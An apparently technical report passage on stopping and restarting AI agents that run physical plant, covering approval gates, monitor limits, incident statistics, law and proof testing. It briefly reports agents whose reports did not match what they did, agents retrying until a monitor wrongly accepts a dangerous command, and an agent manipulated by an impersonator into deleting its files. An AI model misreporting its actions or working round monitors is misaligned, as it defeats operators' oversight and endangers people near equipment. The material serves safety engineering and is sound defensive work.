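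A waiting period is a weaker form of human approval, in which the gate holds the command for a fixed time so that anyone can object. The people running the plant have to decide what the gate does if nobody responds. It should refuse an irreversible command, since otherwise every command would go through when the control room was empty. Both methods depend on how well people review the requests.

They also need software that really waits. In July 2026 Khan, in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), tested six widely used frameworks, the programs on which developers build AI agents. Small test programs, with no AI model involved, checked whether:

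- an action can take effect between a pause for approval and the decision
- a rejected action can still take effect
- a resumed job repeats actions it had already completed
- an action can take effect after a cancellation or a timeout

No framework passed every test that applied to it. Five offer approval before an action, but in all five the action could take effect while approval was pending, so a rejection came too late. The sixth offers review only after the action. In the other tests, three frameworks did not repeat completed work, and one rejects a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. This is a sound choice, because the developer learns about the problem before anyone relies on the timeout.

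Khan then connected four live models to one of the frameworks and gave them three tasks that tend to expose the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, and the rate ranged from zero for one model to 44% for GPT-4o. These figures do not measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. In an independent set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly carried out important actions one at a time.

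Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, keeps blocking rejected actions, releases each action only once, and blocks any further actions from a cancelled job. With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of 1,200 runs. In a trial of 20 customer-service conversations, it released all 20 approved changes and added about a millisecond to each.

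The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block the tools' other connections, so that a tool someone forgot to connect to the gate fails visibly instead of acting unchecked. Formal checking and randomised tests found two errors in SoundGate that ordinary testing had missed. A gate needs as much testing as the software it limits, and this is easier if the gate is small.

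Releasing each action only once would help prevent the restored software from adding the same 60 kg of raw material twice. Each addition would need a permanent label, such as "batch 12, second charge", so the gate could recognise a repeat. But Khan's tests involved software actions such as refunds and e-mails, and a vessel keeps changing while a request waits. An operator might approve more feed at 14:00, and by 14:20 the uncooled peak might be too high to allow it. Khan's gate does not check for this, so a plant would have to run its barrier function again at the moment of release.

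### How enforcement fails

A safeguard can work as designed and still fail because of something it depends on, such as a sensor. If the agent, the filter and the trip all read the same thermometer, one fault in it gives all three a wrong reading.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any gate can achieve with poor sensors. Take two states of the plant, one in which a command is safe and one in which it is dangerous. Let α be the probability that the gate allows the command in the dangerous state and β the probability that it blocks the command in the safe one. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two states, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

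α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the earlier example of the broken coupling, a speed sensor on the stirrer's motor gives the same readings whether or not the stirrer is turning, so δ is 0. If the gate allows feed 99% of the time when the stirrer works, it also allows feed at least 99% of the time when the stirrer isn't turning. Neither a better AI nor more readings from the same sensor can change this, but a sensor on the shaft can because it raises δ.

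Separate sensors also have to work. In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed after its level gauge had stuck. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working either, and vapour from the spilled petrol exploded.

Power supplies can fail in the same way. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and the switchboards that distributed their power. Three reactors that had shut down correctly lost their cooling and melted down. If the resin reactor's main and backup stirrer motors shared a switchboard, its failure would stop both, and the trip would then inject its inhibitor into unstirred liquid.

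Another weakness is that someone may be able to change the limits. If a barrier filter's limit is set to 130 °C instead of 110 °C, the filter still runs correctly but allows unsafe temperatures. In 2017 intruders installed malware on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Those controllers have a physical key that can block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows it. At the reactor, such a key should lock the limits and the sensor calibrations so that the agent's accounts can't change them. Limits also need this protection from any agent that writes control code, because the code may contain them.

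Finally, a safeguard can block an action that people need. An interlock on the Airbus A320 prevents the thrust reversers from deploying until sensors indicate that the aircraft has landed. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 touched down on one side first on a wet runway, which delayed the reversers and wing spoilers by about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Removing the interlock would also be dangerous. In 1991, a reverser deployed in flight on a Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died.

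SoundGate refuses every action when the connection to it fails, which is the right default for payments. At the reactor, the same rule would block an increase in cooling. Engineers therefore have to choose a separate default for each device:

| If the gate fails | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Closes | No more material can build up |
| Cooling | Opens fully, after the feed has closed | With the feed open, strong cooling would let unreacted material collect |
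| Stirrer | Stays at 60 rpm or more, on a separate supply | The inhibitor needs it |
| New batch or recipe | Refused | It can wait |

Cancelling the agent's job should trigger the same defaults, because the gate then refuses the agent's helpful commands along with its harmful ones.

### Fixed and learned monitors

All of these designs need a way to tell whether a command or situation is dangerous. This can be a fixed rule, such as a temperature limit, or an AI model trained to recognise danger.

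Fixed rules are easier to trust because engineers can check every case, prove a maximum response time and expect the same output from the same readings. But a rule can only detect what someone has thought of and can measure, as the 16 missed scenarios in the LabGuard tests show.

A learned monitor can detect things that are hard to put into a formula, such as an odd pattern of commands or a person in a camera image. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes using AI judgement to check changes to cloud infrastructure for mistakes of meaning, which formal limits were not built to catch. It also acknowledges that such a check is right only with some probability, which depends on how well people have calibrated it.

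That probability gets worse if the agent can try again. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands, and its errors are independent. Wan and colleagues calculate that an agent whose proposals are all dangerous has a 40% chance of getting one accepted within ten attempts and a 92% chance within fifty. This can happen without bad intent, because many agents try something else after a refusal.

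Wan and colleagues propose working out the whole range of safe commands from the state of the plant before looking at any request from the agent. The barrier function for the feed does this. At a peak of 100 °C, the limit stays at 2.5 kg a minute however many flows the agent requests, and an error can come only from the estimate of the peak or the model behind it. Even a small chance of error adds up over time. With one decision a minute and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error in an eight-hour batch can reach 4.8%.

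The two kinds of monitor work best together if the learned one can only add restrictions. At the reactor, it might close the feed and call an operator when the agent behaves strangely, but it should have no way to raise a limit or block the trip. The fixed safeguards are then as strong as they would be without it, even when it misses something. A false alarm loses the plant some production, and too many would also be a safety problem because operators would probably switch the monitor off.

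This arrangement does not work if only a learned monitor can detect the danger, as with the woman under the Cruise taxi. Where possible, it is better to change the equipment so that a simple sensor is enough. A light curtain, for example, stops a robot when anything breaks the beam, so the sensor doesn't need to recognise people.

LabGuard divides the work differently, using a language model to help write the rules and a fixed program to enforce them. A chemist can read each translated rule and correct it before the robot moves.

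## Deciding who may intervene, and what the law requires

Many interventions still depend on a person, who has to know that they are allowed to act. The operators at Yokkaichi telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, which the plant could have settled in advance. For each intervention, a plant has to decide who may order it and on what evidence, who may overrule it, and who may restart the equipment afterwards.

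### Who may stop the equipment

The person who first notices a danger often lacks the authority to act on it. Perez explains that US federal rules for process plants assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while other employees have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California went further by requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

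Older railways gave almost everyone who worked near the track the authority to stop a train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried detonators, small explosive charges they could clip to the rail to warn an approaching train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if he then received no further signal, he had to treat that as a danger signal. The same default would suit a reactor controlled by an AI agent, with the agent's failure to respond treated as a danger signal.

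Perez proposes that the law require a clearly marked manual control wherever an agent runs physical equipment, so that anyone present can start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. A stop command sent over a network, by contrast, needs authentication, and a program outside the agent should do the checking. In one case Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

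People who are allowed to stop a machine may still not do it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign led to the faster response, but such reminders cost very little.

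For the reactor, the assignment could look like this:

| Intervention | Who may order it | Evidence needed | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the feed | Anyone on site | Any doubt about the vessel or the agent | Shift supervisor |
| Take control away from the agent | Any operator | Odd commands, or lost contact | Shift supervisor and a process engineer |
| Inject the inhibitor | The automatic trip, or any operator | 95 °C, or failed cooling with the uncooled peak above 110 °C | Plant manager and a safety engineer |

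Nobody may overrule any of these while the danger lasts, and the agent may never do so. The agent may close the feed, but it may not reopen it after a person or the trip has closed it.

If two people disagree, the more cautious one should usually prevail. At a reactor, though, a worried newcomer might mistake switching off the stirrer for a cautious step. The plant should therefore apply the rule only to named actions, such as closing the feed, and exclude the cooling and the stirrer.

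Bypassing a safeguard for maintenance overrides it before it can trigger. The person who runs production should not be able to approve a bypass alone, and every bypass should have an end time and a substitute protection.

### Why a restart needs more evidence than a stop

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after its second fatal crash in five months. China acted on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, all before anyone had established the cause. The United States lifted its order in November 2020, after its regulator had specified a software change and other corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Pilots also needed new training.

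A simple calculation shows why the difference in evidence is reasonable. Suppose a warning leaves a 5% chance that the reactor's agent has a fault that would destroy the vessel. With the earlier figures of €5 million for an explosion and €1,000 for lost production, running the reactor is worth the risk only if that chance is below one in 5,000. A 5% chance is 250 times that threshold, so even a doubtful warning justifies stopping the reactor.

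Suppose that each check before the restart catches nine such faults in ten and never raises a false alarm. One passed check lowers the chance of a fault to about one in 190, two to one in 1,900, and three to one in 19,000. The break-even probability is the same for stopping and restarting, but after a warning it takes three passed checks to bring the chance of a fault back below it. The checks also have to be independent, and restarting the agent three times while watching the same display is closer to one check than to three.

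Waiting is also riskier before the stop than after it. While the reactor is heating up, every minute spent gathering evidence reduces the time left to intervene. Once the vessel is in a lasting safe state, the only loss from waiting is production. The argument is weaker where the stop is itself dangerous or the safe state will last only briefly, and operators then need enough evidence to choose the right stop.

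Equipment can sometimes be restarted before an incident is fully explained. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, they let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. The 787 and 737 MAX orders both required proof that the risk had gone, but Perez notes that neither required the accident investigation to be finished first.

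Before the reactor's agent resumes control, the people responsible should be able to confirm the following:

1. The vessel's real contents and temperature match the records from which the agent will start.
2. The inhibitor tank is full again, and every condition in the trip's contract has just passed its check.
3. Engineers have removed the cause, or the plant no longer depends on the part in doubt.
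4. No command from before the stop is still waiting to go out.
5. At least one of the people who approve the restart does not answer for production targets.
6. The operators can see that the agent is back in control, and it begins with narrower limits than before.

The display should signal when the automation is active again, like the truck button that Herrmann describes. Otherwise an operator who believes the agent is still paused may reach for a valve that the agent is also moving.

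### The pilots of the 737 MAX

In the crashes that led to the grounding of the 737 MAX, the pilots were supposed to intervene but mostly could not. The aircraft had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots were meant to recognise the movement, counter it and cut power to the motor that moved the horizontal tail.

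The safety assessment relied on the pilots doing this quickly. According to a 2020 US House committee report, federal guidelines were based on a response within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as "catastrophic".

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too weak. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Those pilots did cut the power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

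The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail without reproducing the sensor fault behind the movement. A real sensor fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews therefore had to pick out the tail movement among several misleading symptoms, which the pilots in Boeing's tests did not have to do. The Lion Air pilots' manuals also did not describe MCAS.

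The intervention could work. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the power and landed safely, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. But that success is not a reason to rely on the intervention in normal operation, when there is no extra pilot. The operator's response time is an assumption in an intervention contract, like the stirrer speed, and someone has to measure it while every alarm that the real fault would set off is sounding.

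### How quickly and how well people respond

People's response times can vary widely when an automated system asks them to take control. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people used a simulated self-driving car that asked them at intervals to take over again in non-emergency conditions. Drivers who had been watching the road took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper took a median of 6.1 seconds.

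These times measure how soon people took the controls. Working out what has gone wrong is harder. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before an explosion. That is one every two to three seconds, too fast for anyone to diagnose what is wrong with a plant.

Reducing the number of alarms doesn't help if people misread them. Perez describes a toxic gas release that killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. High-pressure alarms sounded, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes.

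People may also understand a warning and still carry on. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance too fast. According to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Most of the other landings presumably end well, which makes it harder to persuade a pilot to abandon the next one. An operator whose last ten interventions turned out to be unnecessary is similarly harder to persuade to intervene again.

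None of this evidence comes from plants run by AI agents, so the figures don't apply directly to them. It does suggest that the people running a plant shouldn't rely on a human response they haven't measured, especially one that is rare and expensive.

### A person in the loop, or a machine that stops itself

Joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, published in December 2025, advises infrastructure operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. It says people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

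Perez argues that requiring human oversight can put a person where "the human is the weakest link". People tend to defer to an automated system even when it is wrong, sometimes override it when it is right, and lose focus when watching a process that rarely needs them. Perez cites Ben Green's review of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that such policies make automated systems look legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. The person may then take the blame for a failure they had no real power to prevent. Perez suggests that in some cases the safest design is a machine that stops itself first and then calls a person.

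The two positions differ less than they appear to. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI actively changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to prompt a person to intervene, so no one has to approve every valve movement. Perez is writing about stopping and does not argue that a machine should decide when to restart.

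The 737 MAX doesn't settle the dispute. Its pilots were the weak link that Perez describes, but the danger came from an automatic protection that acted on one bad reading without anyone's confirmation. Replacing a slow person with an automatic stop helps only if the stop uses better information and does no harm when triggered by mistake.

An automatic stop is the better choice if there is less time than a slow person needs to respond, a reliable sensor measures the danger, and the same action is right in every state. The reactor's trip qualifies as long as its declared conditions hold. A person is the better choice if there are many minutes to spare and the signs are hard to measure, such as an unfamiliar smell or a series of odd messages from the agent. People are also better at choosing between several stops that each have serious drawbacks, but they need regular practice to stay good at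 it.

Approving individual commands is the least promising role for a person. Someone who approves a hundred routine feed changes in a shift will probably stop reading them and approve a dangerous one just as quickly. This is another reason to require approval only for the few irreversible commands that can wait.

### Incidents in which nothing stopped the AI

Perez also tried to establish how often anyone or anything stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He developed the coding rules on 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. Both used the same reports to answer whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements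 by applying rules he had fixed in advance and by judging some cases himself.

Excluding 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental leaves 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies, infrastructure providers, courts or agencies stopped it 209 times, and a technical cut-off inside the system did so only 32 times. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used, and 632 had none, although one was possible.

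Perez found that 506 of those 632 incidents involved a lack of legal or institutional authority to stop the system, and the other 126 a lack of technology. For physical harms the pattern was reversed, with 51 technical gaps and 13 legal ones. This fits the case of a car or robot that cannot detect the person in front of it, where a new legal power would have come too late to help.

The figures for physical harm are weaker evidence about equipment than they appear, because only 24 of the 51 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, which mostly contributed to self-harm or gave harmful medical advice. Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory.

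The 80% is also not the failure rate of emergency stops, because the database collects incidents where something went wrong, and a stop that prevents an accident seldom makes the news. A reactor that trips correctly a hundred times might never appear in the database. The coding rules also don't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop, which raises the share of incidents without one.

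The two models that coded the incidents agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Even where they agreed, they could both be wrong. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen from the harder cases, and changed the coding in five. The division into legal and technical gaps has no agreement figure, and it depends on a rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although this matters less for physical harms. The finding that most recorded harms continued without a stop seems robust, since it also holds for the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, but the reasons they weren't stopped are much less certain.

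### Binding duties and voluntary rules

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written specifically for AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. Perez found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

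The survey excludes laws, such as vehicle codes, that cover older activities now using AI. The figure of seven therefore omits the ordinary process-safety and machinery rules on stopping that still apply to a chemical plant.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act covers the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that supplies it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can intervene or interrupt it, with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority may press the button.

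Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Perez points out that the deployer decides for itself when this duty applies, using instructions that the provider wrote. A plant that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer, and then has both sets of duties.

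These duties cover only high-risk systems. For equipment, these are mainly AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in certain products that need outside safety approval. An agent that runs a resin reactor may fall outside the Act even though the reactor can explode, so the plant's lawyers have to check how the Act classifies it.

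The 2024 text of the AI Act set the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The original timetable may therefore be out of date, and the current consolidated text is the better source for whether a duty applies to a particular plant today.

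The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is more concrete. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Machinery whose control system can change its own behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Most machinery needs an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, only allow a restart by a separate deliberate action. The regulation therefore partly distinguishes stopping from restarting, which the AI laws don't do, but it doesn't specify who in a factory may give the restart command.

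For industrial robots, manufacturers usually use ISO 10218, a voluntary standard that ISO revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and the complete installation around it. The standard distinguishes the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from the protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger. A factory can therefore use both a human and an automatic stop for a robot, with a different restart procedure for each.

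Experts from companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced a broader, non-binding principle. They define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. They recommend responses of increasing severity, from slowing the agent to shutting it off completely. They also assign responsibility for reversing the agent's effects, where necessary, to whoever controls its surroundings.

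Most of this applies well to equipment, and the ban on tampering should extend to indirect routes such as the stirrer. But nobody can keep a promise to reverse an agent's actions "at any point" once a reactor has exploded or a press has closed. A plant that adopts the principle should replace that promise with the list of remaining effects in each intervention contract, and name the person who has to deal with them.

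## Testing that the intervention works, and testing again after changes

The contract for the reactor's trip allows it to fail on at most one demand in a hundred. That figure is only a target until somebody tests the trip. Tests that measure what happens in the vessel can support the figure, but only until something relevant changes.

### Measuring the vessel instead of the signal

The contract defines the safe set as a closed feed and a temperature that has stopped rising, so a test of the stop has to run until instruments show both. It is easy to end the test too early, because the controller may confirm receiving the signal even though the inhibitor valve is stuck, and the valve may open even though the tank behind it is empty.

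*Narrow and Deep* (2026) shows how long a command can take to have its intended effect. In 14 live runs, language-model agents adjusted equipment that controls the air temperature and moisture in a chamber, while a safety layer checked their commands. The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands, nearly all because the agents were not allowed to change that setting or had already changed it as much as they could. In the moisture task, the reading entered its target range 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In the temperature task, this took 57 to 65 minutes in four of the six runs, and the chamber never reached the target range in the other two. A test that ended when the equipment accepted a command would have passed those two runs. The agents' reports did not always match what they had done, so those reports cannot replace instrument readings.

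ISO/IEC makes a similar distinction in its specification on controllability. A change of state begins with a launching phase, which may be too brief to record. An adaptation phase can follow, in which the surroundings react and the system adjusts until it is stable. At the reactor, launching takes a few seconds and adaptation lasts until the inhibitor has spread.

The specification also describes how a system can return to its original state and try again after a failed change of state. That would be a bad default for the trip, because the original state is a vessel at 95 °C and rising. The test plan therefore needs a case in which the trip fails, to check that the alarm to clear the building goes off without waiting for a second attempt.

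ISO/IEC divides controllability tests into functional and non-functional tests, and adds retrospective validation. In ordinary engineering usage, functional tests check whether a device does what it should. One such test of the trip checks whether the feed closes at 95 °C while the agent is requesting more. Non-functional tests check how well the device does its job, such as how long the trip takes when the control network is overloaded or the main power is off.

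Retrospective validation usually means judging a system from the records of its past operation. After a year, the engineers could check the conditions, time taken and remaining effects of every real trip, pause and near miss against the contract. This can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, but only after they have occurred at the plant.

### From simulation to the working plant

Engineers normally test in stages, so that the cheap and harmless tests find most of the faults before anyone puts a hot vessel at risk. The reactor's trip could go through four:

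| Stage | Example of a test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of faults at random moments in a batch | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as poor mixing |
| Real controllers, simulated vessel | Cut the network cable while the agent is raising the feed | Stuck valves and blocked pipes |
| Real vessel, harmless liquid | Inject dye in place of inhibitor and time how long it takes to spread | Whether the inhibitor stops the reaction |
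| Working plant | Heat the sensor to 95 °C in a bath and watch the valves | Conditions that were absent on the day |

Running the same simulated faults with the safeguard on and off is worthwhile, because otherwise a safeguard can seem to work when there was nothing for it to prevent. In an invented example from Srivastava, failures cause harm in 12 of 40 runs without a safeguard and in 1 of 80 with it. These rates, 30% and 1.25%, suggest that the safeguard prevents 96% of the harm. But the highest plausible rate with the safeguard is 0.41 times the lowest plausible rate without it, so the runs firmly support only a 59% reduction.

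Vyas and Mercangöz made this kind of comparison on their simulated chemical plant. With no agent, 18 of the fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With an agent running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small and now old model, there were 13 stops when nothing checked its actions, 7 when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when a language model judged them. The difference between 13 and 15 could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the judge helped. Operators who installed the judge without testing it might have counted it as a safeguard.

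The second stage connects the real industrial controller and trip logic to a computer that simulates the vessel. It finds faults that a pure simulation misses, such as a controller that keeps the last feed setting when the agent stops sending commands, or two devices that interpret a zero signal differently, one as "closed" and the other as "no reading". The engineers can also replace the agent with a program that sends random commands, since the trip is meant to work whatever the agent does.

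The third stage needs a liquid as thick as the resin at its thickest, late in a batch, because the inhibitor would spread through water much too quickly. This is also the time to cut the power to the real pumps and check that the springs close the feed and open the cooling valve. Chemists can test separately, on small samples, whether the inhibitor stops the reaction.

The last stage includes proof tests, which are run periodically to reveal hidden faults in a safeguard. A test with reacting resin should use little enough raw material that the temperature would stay below 110 °C without cooling, so that the vessel is safe even if the trip fails.

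The AI controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant went through a comparable sequence. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, Yokogawa first exposed them to disturbances in a detailed simulator. It then introduced them one subsection of the gas-treatment unit at a time, and finally connected them to the existing control system with its interlocks intact. Those tests concerned how well the controllers ran the plant, so separate tests are needed to check whether people can take control back from them.

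### Why the target needs 299 tests

If the trip fails on a share p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A trip that fails on 1% of demands has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, and a less reliable trip has an even smaller chance. If the trip passes all 299, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of demands. For the same confidence, Srivastava gives 29 tests for a failure probability of 0.1 and 2,995 for 0.001.

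A trip needs to be much better than its target to pass reliably. One that fails on 0.5% of demands meets the target comfortably, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. Allowing for one failure takes 473 tests, and the engineers have to decide this before testing starts. A team that repeats the series until it succeeds has about a 40% chance of passing a trip that fails on 1% of demands within ten attempts. After a repair, the count starts again at zero, because the earlier tests were of a different device.

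At €30,000 for each ruined batch, 299 full tests would also cost almost €9 million, more than the €5 million of damage from an explosion. Most of the tests therefore have to take place at the earlier stages, on separate parts of the trip. If the engineers test the sensor, the logic, the valves and the mixing separately, they have to divide both the allowed 1% failure rate and the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among the four parts. With an equal split, each part needs 1,751 tests without a failure. A computer can run that many tests of the logic overnight, but running that many tests of the mixing is unrealistic.

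For the mixing, measured times are more informative than passes and failures. Suppose 30 runs of the whole sequence at 60 rpm take an average of 90 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5. About half of them have then exceeded the contract's limit of 90 seconds although nothing failed, because the limit came from adding up typical times. If the times follow a normal distribution, statistical tables give a factor of about 3.06 for 30 measurements, and the engineers can say with 95% confidence that 99% of runs take less than

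90 + 3.06 × 5 ≈ 105 seconds.

They could raise the limit to 110 seconds, by which time the contents would have reached about 107 °C at the fastest heating rate the contract allows. Or they could keep the 90-second limit and raise the minimum stirrer speed to about 85 rpm. Either way, 30 measurements give as much evidence as 299 passed tests, but only about ordinary variation. They don't show how often a valve fails to open at all, because that failure doesn't belong to the same distribution as slow openings.

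### How often to repeat a proof test

A series of tests in one week says little about what rust or dried resin will do to the inhibitor valve over the following eleven months. Nobody notices such a fault until the next test or the next demand. Let λ be the rate at which undetected dangerous failures occur and T the interval between proof tests. The chance that the trip has failed by time t after a test is about λt, which rises from 0 to λT. Its average is

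λT/2.

With 0.02 such failures a year and a yearly test, the average probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. The probability rises from almost zero just after a test to almost 0.02 just before the next one. Testing every six months halves the average to 0.005.

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that demands come at random times, and that each test finds every fault, after which the plant repairs it at once. The assumption about finding every fault is the one most likely to be wrong. Suppose the yearly test checks that the valve opens but does not check the nozzle behind it, and so misses 20% of the dangerous faults, which remain until an overhaul after ten years. The average over the ten years is then

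0.8 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.028,

almost three times the target. More frequent testing improves only the first term.

Tests can also introduce faults. If technicians forget to reopen a hand valve after one test in a hundred, and nobody notices before the next test, this alone adds 0.01 to the probability that the intervention fails when needed. A second person should therefore check the valves after every test.

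The rate of 0.02 also needs evidence. To support it with 95% confidence, the engineers need about 150 years of operation without a dangerous failure, added up across all devices of the same type. One plant can't accumulate that much operation, so engineers usually rely on records from many plants, but the valves in those plants may never have handled anything as sticky as resin.

The 299 tests cover failures of a trip that was in working order when each test began, and the proof-test formula covers hidden faults that develop later. If each kind of failure is allowed a probability of 0.01, the total could be about 0.02, twice the contract's limit. Dividing the 0.01 limit equally between them would require 598 tests without a failure and a proof test every six months.

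### What the arithmetic leaves out

Neither calculation covers design errors. If the trip's program contains a mistake that matters only when the sensor and the network fail together, the program can pass any number of tests that don't include both failures. Repeating an identical test adds no evidence if the program always responds the same way. The defect in Chernobyl's control rods was also in the design, so even perfectly maintained rods would have had it.

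The result also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Srivastava assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the system's real operating conditions. If every test takes place early in a batch, 299 passes are no evidence that the intervention works with the thick resin near the end. It is better to test under conditions drawn at random from those in which demands are likely, but 299 tests still have a 74% chance of missing a condition present on one demand in a thousand.

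The engineers should therefore add tests at the edges of the declared conditions, such as a stirrer at exactly 60 rpm and a sensor that reads 2 °C low, with the resin at its thickest. They can't test every state of the agent this way. ISO/IEC points out that nobody can fully determine the possible outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so unidentified states may always exist. That is another reason to design a trip that works whatever state the agent is in.

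### The sensor that no agent questioned

Few tests have examined what AI agents do when the equipment gives them false readings. In the RISE trial, the agents did not notice that the kiln's moisture sensor was drifting, and they lost the simulated timber as a result. The trial's design is a useful model for tests at other plants, because it gave the agents a realistic job rather than simply asking them whether a sensor was wrong.

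Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or give the number of runs, the size of the drift or the other readings available to the agents, so it is unclear whether the models overlooked the evidence or never had any. Joakim Eriksson of RISE, who built the simulator, emphasises that tools determine what an agent can see and do, and therefore how well it can perform and how much harm it can cause. The trial is part of the OTTO project, which runs until April 2029 and includes later pilots in production, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026). This is an early result, and better models or tools could change it.

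RISE is working on adding descriptions to sensor data, such as what each sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 degrees, for example, may be normal in a kiln but indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The descriptions should help catch gross errors, but not necessarily a slow drift, because the false reading can stay within the plausible range.

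A drift test for the reactor could start by making one temperature reading fall by 1 °C an hour relative to the true value. The comparison with the second sensor should raise an alarm after two hours. In the next test, both readings drift together, as they might if resin coated both sensors. The comparison then never raises an alarm, and the agent slowly lets the vessel get hotter. The drift can still be detected from the cooling, because the jacket has to remove more heat than a reactor at 80 °C should produce. If neither the agent nor any other part of the plant checks this, the test has revealed a missing check, which the engineers can add as a simple heat-balance calculation whichever AI model the plant uses.

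### Planting errors to test the overseers

The people and AI monitors that watch the agent also need testing. Srivastava would not count an overseer as a safeguard until someone has planted errors among its normal work and measured how many it catches at a realistic workload. The test also measures how often the overseer approves recommendations known to be wrong, how often it rejects correct ones, and whether it raises the alarm before harm could occur. Wrongful rejections matter because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every planted error and still be useless. Very short review times and almost universal approval suggest that the reviewer is not reading the requests.

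If the overseer cannot block or reverse the action, the claim that it protects anyone fails, whatever its score. Where the consequences are serious, Srivastava also does not accept a team's measurements of its own oversight.

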